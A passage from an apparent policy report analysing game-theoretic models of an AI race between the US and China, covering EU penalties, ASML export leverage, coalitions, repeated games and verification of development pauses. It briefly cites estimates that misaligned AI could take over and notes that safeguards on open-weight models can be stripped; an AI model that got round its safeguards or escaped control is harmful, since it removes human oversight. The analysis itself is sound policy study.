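The penalty also has to apply to both the US and China. If the EU imposed a penalty of only 2, and only on the US, China would still race whatever the US did, and the US would race in response. A penalty of 12 on the US alone would make the US restrain itself, but China would then race alone. The EU would have changed who was likely to win but would still suffer the shared loss of 10.

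### Market access and ASML

In practice, a penalty could be a fine, exclusion from the European market or a refusal to sell essential equipment. Each hurts one country more than the other.

The EU's main leverage over American companies is access to its market. According to Perboli and colleagues, fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The company pays the fine, so the US government's payoff falls only to the extent that the government values the company's European business. If the government wants to lead in AI mainly for military reasons, it may care little about lost sales in Europe. A laboratory working directly for a government might have no European sales to lose.

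The EU market gives the EU less leverage over China, because Chinese developers release many of their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for free. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different AI models. A European ban on such a model would be hard to enforce and would cost its developer little revenue.

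The EU's best-known source of influence over hardware is ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. A red line at the manufacture of advanced chips, as Abecassis proposes, would depend heavily on ASML's machines. But installed machines keep working, so a refusal to sell more would limit future chip production much more than current production. The Dutch government, not the European Commission, grants the export licences, so treating the EU as one player is particularly misleading here. The machines also contain American components, which gives the US government influence over where they go.

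In line with American policy, the Netherlands has so far kept the most advanced machines out of China. These restrictions may reduce China's gain from racing by making its efforts less effective. But they do not penalize racing, because China would face them even if it held back. To give China a reason to hold back, the Netherlands would have to offer to relax the restrictions in return, and the US would probably object.

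The same machines could in theory give Europe leverage over the US. Lancieri and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the processors used to train large AI models and depends on ASML. But cutting off TSMC would hurt the world's chip supply, including Europe's, so it is hard to believe that any European government would do it.

### Dependence on the US

The US could respond to a European penalty with one of its own. Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026) reports that three non-EU companies hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the largest European providers hold about 2 per cent each. The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* reports that EU-based private equity and venture capital firms invested almost as much in American AI companies in 2025 ($6.21 billion) as in European ones ($6.8 billion).

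Simpson's *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy* quotes a study for the European Parliament that calls the EU "inherently vulnerable to geopolitically driven coercion" because it relies on foreign digital infrastructure. Lawfare argues that Washington has made other governments aware of the same risk by showing that access to American models can disappear overnight.

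This dependence affects whether a European threat is credible. In the example, persuading both rivals to hold back is worth 10 to the EU. If a penalty law has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, it is worth 3 to the EU on average, and the EU should adopt it only if it expects American retaliation to do less harm than that. Once a race has begun and nothing will stop it, enforcing the penalty only exposes the EU to retaliation, so the threat is not credible, just as a threat of ruinous sabotage is not. A law that obliges officials to impose fines makes it harder to back down, but politicians can amend laws and officials can be slow to apply them.

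Brookings (2026) finds that almost no country can feasibly control every layer of AI, because the supply chain crosses so many borders. A more modest aim is mutual dependence. *Digital Sovereignty Strategies for Every Nation* (2023) recommends "sovereignty by Nash equilibrium" to states that cannot be self-sufficient. Its example is two states that carry each other's internet traffic because a state that refused would put its own traffic at risk.

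Mutual dependence may protect Europe, since the US relies on European lithography and Europe relies on American cloud services. But a government can cut off a cloud service in a day, whereas withholding new lithography machines takes years to have its full effect, so Europe would suffer first in a short confrontation.

The EU could also affect the race without threatening anyone, by funding safety research. The US would have little reason to retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of a safety standard, which advances at a fixed speed set outside the game. If the standard advances faster, holding back is an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions, and racing under a narrower one. But in the simplest version of the model, where risk rises in proportion to the AI's distance above the standard, racing can remain an equilibrium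 even if safety advances almost as fast as AI.

### Coalitions with middle powers

The EU could look for partners to make its penalty larger. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how others deploy their models. Such a government cannot regulate a model during development, but it can decide what a developer must show before selling there. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes middle powers and emerging economies as increasingly crucial partners, consumers and suppliers, and argues that the US has only a short time to shape how AI spreads.

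In the example, if partners raised the penalty from 2 to 6, the confidence each rival needed would fall from 90 to 50 per cent. Retaliation might also threaten each member less, since punishing many trading partners at once would be costly for the US.

The members of a coalition meant to solve a prisoner's dilemma between the US and China can face a smaller one among themselves. Every member benefits if the coalition stops a race, but each also gains by offering companies a lighter regime than its partners do. Lancieri and colleagues describe this difficulty for Ireland. Suppose each of three members adds 2 to the penalty. If one drops out to attract AI investment, the penalty falls to 4 and the required confidence rises to 70 per cent. The defector keeps the investment and still shares whatever protection is left.

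Europe's position is also unsettled. The Loop describes it as part of one coalition while trying to keep enough autonomy to build another centre of influence. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) maps the EU and the middle powers as separate actors, which suggests that their interests may differ. A government that hopes to host a leading AI company will want different rules from one that expects only to buy AI.

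MIRI's draft treaty gives such states a secondary role. MIRI prefers few parties because a small group can respond faster. The US and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, and other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development might join later. By those criteria, the Netherlands has a better claim to a seat than most larger countries, since it can withhold something both the US and China need.

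## What coming first is worth and who bears the damage

In models with two or three players, a country's choice depends on whether it gains more by racing than its own racing adds to the damage it suffers. Those who predict a race and those who predict restraint mostly accept this reasoning, but they disagree about the size of the gain and the added damage.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

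In the RAND model, a single racing country causes all of the shared damage c, so a country's best response to a rival that races is always to race too. In the extension below, which does not come from Abraham and colleagues, a second racer can add further damage d to both countries.

A country that races still gains g − c if its rival restrains, but it now gains g − d if its rival races. There are four cases when g is 16, as in the earlier examples.

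| | d below 16 | d above 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **c below 16** | Prisoner's dilemma: both race | Chicken: one races and the other restrains |
| **c above 16** | Trust game: both restrain or both race | Both restrain |

Chicken, which Abraham and colleagues thought unrealistic in their own model, here needs only a second racer who is more dangerous than the first. The payoffs with c at 10 and d at 20 are:

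| c = 10, d = 20 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 60, 60 | **34, 66** |
| **US races** | **66, 34** | 30, 30 |

If both c and d are above 16, restraint is the dominant strategy and neither country needs to trust the other. A positive d below 16 still makes restraint easier. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, a country expects its own racing to add pc + (1 − p)d to the damage, and it should restrain when that exceeds g. With c at 25, p must be above 64 per cent if d is zero, but only above 40 per cent if d is 10.

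The size of d depends on where the danger comes from. Roussel and colleagues assume it comes only from the winner. In their main example, when countries are level, one racer creates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe and two create a 15 per cent chance, so the second adds less than a quarter as much as the first. A second racer adds far more if an accident in any project can ruin everyone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes this for three AI companies that together create a 75 per cent risk. By the same arithmetic, one racing company would create a 37 per cent risk and two a 60 per cent risk, so the second adds 63 per cent as much as the first.

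With g at 16, the trust game then covers a much narrower range. With the ratio from Roussel and colleagues, it lasts until c reaches about 72. With Gan's ratio, restraint becomes the only equilibrium when c reaches about 25. The game becomes chicken only if two racers create a danger that one alone does not, such as a war between them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, think most of the risks are present once a rival races, which would put d well below c.

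### How quickly rivals catch up

The racing gain g depends on the first-mover advantage. Nobody can measure that advantage before AGI exists, but the speed at which rivals catch up today gives some indication of how long a lead might last.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models from any country have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

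In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute measured recent open-weight models as four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A later data insight from October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, puts the lag at six to seven months.

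Other sources describe a much smaller gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap between the top US and Chinese models has almost completely closed, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), from a state newspaper, puts it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These figures compare performance, while the larger estimates measure time, and a model can score within a few points of the leader and still be months behind. Public tests may also make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that these tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The gap may not keep shrinking, either. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation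 (training a model on a rival's outputs).

This evidence best supports a lag of about half a year, though it mostly concerns released models and could miss a lead that a company keeps private. How much half a year matters depends on how fast AI is improving, so the same lag could be a minor inconvenience now and decisive later. In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in about three months. A rival following the same path seven months behind would be only a quarter of the way along when the leader finished, and a rival four months behind would be about 40 per cent of the way.

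### What a lead is worth

Even a long lead may not let a country dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AGI would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to take control of everyone else. AI may improve in many small steps, none of which is decisive. A country might then need to be 15 steps ahead, because followers can catch up by copying or stealing its advances. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would stop the most capable state attackers. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

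The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion could occur, in which AI improves itself so fast that a small lead becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who admit that none of their points is conclusive, answer that such speed makes losing control more likely, and a government gains no advantage from an AI it doesn't control. That is a good reason to lower the estimated value of coming first, but a government that trusts its engineers to keep control will still see value in it.

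Their payoff tables make the case look weaker than it is. They start with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, then cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because it may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer a dominant strategy. This is barely true, because a country gets 3 either way if its rival restrains itself, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. A country with any doubt about its rival's restraint should therefore still race. But they subtract the danger only when both countries race, although they argue that a single racer creates most of it. Subtracting it from a lone racer's payoff too would take that payoff below 3 and produce a trust game.

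Coming second could also be worth more than the race models usually assume. In *The smart second mover*, Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo argue that Europe should stop trying to match American and Chinese AI models and concentrate on using AI quickly and well. If competition makes AI cheap, they say, the profits may go to the industries that apply it best. They cite the United States and Germany, which did well in the nineteenth century with technology that Britain had pioneered. In a 2026 policy brief, CSDS, a Brussels research centre, also sees value shifting from infrastructure towards business applications.

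In the RAND example, raising the second mover's payoff from 20 to 70 would cut g from 16 to 6.

However, Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument covers only the commercial value of coming first, which won't much reassure a government that fears military domination. It also depends on competition among several suppliers. With only a few, Europe's industries could end up like its hotels, which pay one booking platform up to 30 per cent in fees. Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede in *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* that Europe lacks the layer of firms that turn general-purpose AI into products for particular sectors. Their strategy also calls for removing parts of the AI Act so that companies can adopt AI faster, so it isn't restraint for the sake of safety.

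A rival that can catch up quickly loses less by coming second, which lowers g. But catching up also narrows the gap between rivals, which can make extra speed more likely to decide who wins. Open-weight models can also add to the damage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, warns that people who run such models themselves can get around the safeguards.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent.

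The 15 per cent cannot be calculated from these figures. The share of researchers who see a serious risk is not a probability of disaster, and the 31 per cent includes outcomes that are bad but far from catastrophic. The figures also don't show how much riskier a hurried project is than a careful one, which the model requires. Roussel and colleagues set the careful project's risk to zero, so they attribute the entire 15 per cent to haste.

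Other modellers choose very different numbers. Gan uses 75 per cent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and tries a lower case of 25 per cent, which is a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

This choice changes which game the countries are playing. The table below applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest. It holds the speed gained by racing fixed and varies only the risk. C is again the damage from losing control, relative to the value of a safe win.

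| Chance that a racing winner loses control | Pause is the best reply to a pause when C is at least | Pause is the best reply to a race when C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15 per cent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 31 per cent | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 75 per cent | 0 | 0 |

If both governments put C at 5, they race when the risk is 5 per cent, face a trust game at 15 per cent and pause at 31 per cent. At 75 per cent they would pause even if losing control were no worse than losing the race. The surveys therefore can't show which game the countries are playing, because the plausible range of answers includes all three.

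Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising. Their evidence includes the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures. It also includes two American polls from the same year. In one, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and in the other, 61 per cent thought AI posed risks to humanity. A 2025 poll found that 64 per cent opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe.

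These polls show widespread worry, but they asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. The official steps that Roussel and colleagues cite are a better sign of change. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and by May 2024 ten countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. But a government can set up an institute without believing the danger is great enough to justify giving up a lead. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports concern in both the United States and China. This is more relevant to the model than American polls, but it doesn't show how much either government would sacrifice.

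### What makes competitors hurry

Gan distinguishes three reasons to develop AI quickly: impatience, danger that falls partly on others, and the chance to win a prize. The players in the model are companies, but the reasons also apply to countries. Each company decides how much computing power to devote to more capable AI. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up, and a catastrophe in any company's project destroys what all of them stand to gain.

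Consider one company deciding whether to take an extra month. Later rewards are worth less, which costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff. Rivals also become more likely to win the prize, which costs another 2.5 per cent. The total is 2.75 per cent. But with three companies, the delay reduces only the company's own third of the danger. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the total hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least three times 2.75, or 8.25 per cent. Gan's general formula for this hurdle is

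Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) the sensitivity of the contest to arriving early, and π the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of the hurdle, the shared hazard for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would require a reduction of only 0.25 per cent, because delaying everyone equally leaves their chances of winning unchanged.

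When the three companies race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6 per cent. If they still act separately but speed no longer affects who wins, they take 55 months, with a 12 per cent chance. Removing the contest alone therefore lowers the chance by 63 percentage points, compared with 69 under the common rule. It lowers the chance by much less if the companies already count the full hazard their own research creates, because competing to win and ignoring part of that hazard strengthen each other as reasons for speed.

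| | 75 per cent risk at full speed | 25 per cent risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Average | 65 per cent | 44 per cent |

Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the contest's strength to produce that result, so these figures are not measurements of real companies. The 7.5 points are the part that the other two reasons don't explain.

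If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no contest strength produces the assumed race, probably because impatience and the shared hazard would then be enough to make companies go even faster. Survey medians of 5 to 10 per cent are below that threshold, although Gan reasonably argues that the risk should be higher for a full-speed race than in a general forecast.

The calculation suggests a way to slow a race without a speed limit. If every company published its discoveries at once, no company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance the whole industry and increase its danger. In the model, companies would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Actual open-weight releases share much less than this, because they arrive late and companies keep some research private. The common rule is based only on the companies' own losses, so a regulator that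 also counted the public's losses might want an even slower pace.

### When countries see different payoffs

Governments act on the payoffs they perceive, which may be wrong. Suppose a race would cost each country 25, with g at 16 and no added damage from a second racer, but both governments believe the cost is 10. Racing then looks dominant, so both race and expect 50 each. They get 35 each, whereas mutual restraint would have given them 60 each. Overestimating the prize can lead to the same mistake.

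Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may also lead its rival to believe it must race to protect itself, even if the true payoffs haven't changed. They are more confident of this effect than of the exact numbers in their tables.

Countries may also bear different shares of the damage. No country can escape extinction, but some might be better protected against cyberattacks or economic disruption. In the RAND model, both countries race if either one's cost is below g.

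The extra damage d can break that chain. Suppose China profits so much from adopting other countries' AI that it values coming second at 80, while the US values it at 20. China's g is then 4, compared with 16 for the US. With c at 10 and d at 5 for both, racing is dominant for the US and restraint is dominant for China, so the US races alone. When the US races, China gets 76 by holding back and 75 by joining in.

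Countries can also disagree so that no pair of definite choices is stable. Let g be 16 for both. The US thinks the first racer does most of the harm, with c at 25 and d at 5, so it wants to match China. China thinks the danger comes mainly from two countries racing at once, with c at 10 and d at 20, so it wants to do the opposite of the US. If both restrain, China gains by racing. The US then gains by racing too, after which China prefers to restrain, and then so does the US. The only equilibrium is mixed, with the US restraining 40 per cent of the time and China 55 per cent.

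## How repeated choices and hidden information change the equilibrium

Most of the models so far give each country a single choice, without seeing the other's. In practice, governments watch each other and revise their AI policies. A country may then hold back this year because it expects that racing now would lead its rival to race next year.

### How the threat of a later race works

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each country gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4. The countries could play this game repeatedly, with both following a strategy called grim trigger, which is to show restraint until somebody races and then race for ever. A country that broke this arrangement would gain 1 in that round and lose 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always one half, the country can expect one more round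 on average, so the gain and the loss cancel out. If the chance is higher, restraint is the better choice.

This is an example of the folk theorem in game theory. Players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation in a game with no known end, even if each would defect in a single round.

Restraint breaks down if both countries know which round is last. If it is the tenth, both race in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. Restraint in the ninth round then earns nothing, because the race in the tenth will happen anyway, so both race in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A pact with a fixed expiry date could have this problem unless both sides expected to renew it. A known end does less harm in a trust game, because mutual restraint can be an equilibrium even in the last round.

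The threat must also pass the test of subgame perfection from the section on sabotage, which requires that a country be willing to carry it out. Grim trigger passes because racing is the best reply to a rival that will race for ever. In practice, though, the threat is weaker, because both countries would be better off forgiving a breach and returning to restraint, and a country that expects forgiveness has less to fear from committing one.

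### RAND's repeated race

In the ordinary repeated game, a cheated player always gets a chance to punish, but in a race to AGI it may not, because the game ends when one country succeeds. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries choose again each round, with probability p that AGI does not arrive in that round. (In earlier sections p was a country's confidence in its rival.) If AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs from the one-shot model. If it doesn't, each country receives an interim return from ordinary progress in AI: C if both restrain, D if both race, and F for a country that races alone.

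Write M for 0.5A + 0.5B, the payoff from mutual restraint when AGI arrives. Countries that always restrain can expect p/(1 − p) rounds without AGI, so each expects

M + pC/(1 − p).

Now suppose one country races while the other restrains. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives at once and the racer expects M + g − c. With probability p, it doesn't arrive. The racer then collects F, and under grim trigger both countries race until AGI comes, which is worth M − c + pD/(1 − p) to each. Restraint is the better choice when

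M + pC/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(M + g − c) + p[F + M − c + pD/(1 − p)],

which simplifies to

c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D).

The left side is the total loss from a breach, which includes the shared damage and any interim returns lost because both countries race from then on. The right side is the gain from the breach, which is the racing gain if AGI arrives at once or one round of extra interim returns if it doesn't.

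In the one-shot game, a racing gain of 16 and a shared cost of 10 made racing dominant. This example keeps those values and sets C and D to 0 and F to 5. At p = 0.9, a breach brings 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.1, which is less than the cost of 10, so restraint holds. At p = 0.5, it brings 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 5 = 10.5, so restraint fails. Restraint fails whenever p is below 6/11, or about 55 per cent, because AGI is then too likely to arrive before the other country can respond.

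The ability to respond does all the work in this example. Abraham and colleagues also solve a version in which each country picks one speed and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium only if

(g − c)(1 − p)/p < C − F.

With the same numbers, the right side is −5, so restraint fails for every value of p. It could hold only if careful development had a higher payoff than racing in the meantime. If C were 1 and F were 0, for example, p would have to exceed 86 per cent.

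Under grim trigger too, a distant AGI can make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose mutual racing brings better products sooner, so that D is 1 while C stays at 0. A long wait then makes the race more attractive, and restraint holds only if p is between two thirds and three quarters. Abraham and colleagues expect patience to help sustain restraint when C is greater than D, which is plausible if haste causes serious accidents, but they don't test this.

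They also keep p the same in every round, and suggest that future work let it change as knowledge accumulates. Suppose, for example, that both governments know p will be 0.9 for five years and 0.5 after that. Restraint fails from the sixth year, so a race is certain to start then if AGI hasn't arrived. A country that races in the fifth year therefore loses nothing later and gains 5.1 on average. Both countries race that year and, by the argument about the last round, in every year before it. Confident public forecasts of when AGI will be close could thus weaken an agreement long before that date, while uncertainty about the date would help preserve it.

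### When safety sets the pace

In the RAND model, countries choose between two speeds and the danger of racing is constant. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, two firms can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at any moment, and each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety standard described earlier, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, is a threshold that rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh call this speed g, but this report calls it v to avoid confusion with the racing gain. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and the risk of one stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. Existing systems above the threshold stay dangerous even during a pause.

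In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. They compare perpetual racing with "pacing", in which equally capable firms at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster at which a race from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which may rise.

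| Effective hazard | Result | With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both are equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − v)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not | Above 1 |

These results cover strategies that depend only on current capability and safety, not on past actions. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get if both race instead of pace. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both prefer the race. The upper cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above this cutoff, even a firm that expects its rival to race does better to slow down for a while, because the leader alone determines the risk and can remove it until the rival catches up.

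The middle range is a trust game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader at the threshold whose rival is racing gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival draws level and then resumes racing. This small difference is enough to keep the race going.

Pacing can also come too late. If firms that are level with each other are already far enough above the threshold, racing is their best choice even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed for too long. An agreement to slow down might therefore work at one date and fail a few years later, even if nobody's preferences change.

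Strategies that respond to past behaviour make less difference here than in the RAND model. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing only if pacing together is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together. With these profits, that condition gives the same lower cutoff as before. Below it, perpetual racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome for firms that start level at the threshold, provided they discount the future heavily enough that the discount rate plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example. Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations use a discount rate of 3, which is too low for this theorem to apply. Permanent pacing would still fail there, but the theorem does not rule out other patterns. In part of the middle range, cooperation can itself be unsafe, because two patient firms can earn more by taking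 turns at risky development than by pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest applying this model to the US and China, but that takes some care because the model's firms lose only their profits in a disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society, and a government presumably counts more of that harm than a company does. Governments may also care more about their relative position, which would bring β closer to α. If β rises from 1 to 1.8 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because rivals gain little when both race. The upper cutoff stays at 1, so racing remains an equilibrium over the same range. Intense rivalry therefore makes a pact possible at lower levels of danger but doesn't make the rivals any more likely to reach one.

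Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm deploys its internal model after a fixed lag. Until then, the model is invisible to the firm's rival, earns no profits and creates no risk. A firm that breaks an agreement can therefore race unseen for the whole lag and keep its lead even if its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the example's discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, it is only about 0.09. Rivals therefore need to learn of each other's progress faster when the technology is less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag.

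### When knowing more makes things worse

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 race model, teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. Knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger in this model, so it may not be best for rivals to know as much about each other as possible.

A small extension of the RAND game shows how this can happen. Suppose the gain from racing is 24 if the two countries are level and 4 if one is far ahead, both cases are equally likely, and the shared cost is 16. If neither country knows which case it is in, the expected gain is 14, which is less than the cost, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If they learn that they are level, the gain exceeds the cost and both race. Once the countries know which case they are in, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only when one is far ahead.

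The effect reverses if the shared cost is 10. Countries that don't know the gap then always race, because 14 is more than 10, while countries that know they are far apart can hold back. Information helps or harms depending on what the countries would have done without it.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied this question in a 2024 article on international technology races. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, they solve for countries' safety choices under different assumptions about what each country knows of national capabilities, and ask how risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. Decisiveness matters in the example too, because if a small lead gave little advantage, countries would gain about as much from racing whether or not they were level, and learning the gap would rarely change their choices.

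Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose only once. A team that learns of its rival's progress can use the knowledge to decide how much to skimp on safety, but not to punish a broken promise. This removes much of the apparent conflict between the model and the case for transparency. Before any agreement exists, news that a rival is close behind may start a race, but under an agreement each side needs to know whether the other is complying. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a country is keeping to a limit without revealing how good its best model is, though this is hard in practice.

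### Private information and costly signals

A country also has private information about its own intentions. In such a game, each player has a "type" that it knows and its rival can only guess. A strategy specifies what each type would do, and in equilibrium each type's choice is a best reply given the player's beliefs about the other's type. As the section on restraint showed, two countries that both fear a race may race anyway because neither is sure that the other fears it too.

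The countries could tell each other whether they fear a race, but a confident country has a reason to lie. Suppose the US will hold back if it believes that China fears a race, and China's racing gain is 16. If China does fear a race and puts the shared cost at 25, convincing the US raises its payoff from 35 to 60, a gain of 25. If China is confident and puts the cost at 10, deceiving the US lets it race alone for 66 instead of 50, a gain of 16. Both types would therefore claim to be afraid, so the US would learn nothing from the claim.

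A country can send a credible signal by taking a step that lowers its own payoff, even when its statements would not be believed. If China took a step that lowered its payoff by 20, such as closing a major programme, the US could infer that China was afraid, because a confident China would not give up 20 to gain 16. In general, the loss has to lie between g and c. Inspections are a better signal because an honest country loses fairly little by accepting them, while a country that intends to race loses a great deal.

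*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that race until they choose to stop for good. Danger arises only while the leading firm is still advancing. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will follow. If they learn of a stop slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is the hardest type to deal with, a "crazy" one that keeps racing whatever happens.

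Fudenberg and Koh find that whether firms stop racing depends on trust, meaning the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational. In their illustrative example, a firm learns that its rival has stopped after an average delay of two units of time. If the probability is below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping together and racing on are both equilibria. Above 17 per cent, two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever. These thresholds are low because the example assumes an extremely dangerous technology, with a hazard ten times the discount rate. Firms would need more trust if the technology were less dangerous.

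Faster news can make agreement harder in this model. Suppose the chance that the rival is rational is about 8 per cent. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, within the range the model covers, the two firms can agree to stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, each prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so the agreement collapses. If it takes less than about 0.6, a firm does better to stop first and rely on the other to follow. Half-built monitoring could therefore be worse than none if each government used it as an excuse to wait for the other. Fudenberg and Koh mention the US and China as a possible application of this model too, though its firms can never restart, whereas governments could.

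### What verification must detect, and how fast

Abraham and colleagues observe that punishment works only if countries can detect a breach. The agreement determines what inspectors should look for. *Agreements Have a Clock*, the companion to Gan's paper on AI companies, uses the AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause as its test case. Under the plan, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

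The paper mainly argues that a finding is useful only if it comes in time. In its main example, a follower is six months behind a leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and it has less left to absorb as the gap closes. These 12 months are the leader's "response window".

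In the example, a pause pays each country 2.5 and a race pays 1.0. A country that advances secretly and goes unanswered gets 3.2, while its rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0. Let q be the probability of a timely finding. Compliance is the better choice when

2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q),

so q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. Inspectors who would miss two breaches out of three could still deter one.

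The window shrinks during a pause because computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in the example. A secret project launched later therefore catches up faster, even though the visible gap has not changed. Inspectors then have to work harder to achieve the same 32 per cent, and the cost eventually cancels out the benefit of the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
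|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

With a race payoff of 1.0, both countries prefer to pause until month 18.9, after which they are unwilling to pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after a finding, the date falls to month 10.9. If the agreement also commits both sides to the same safety research and verifies that research, it lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more.

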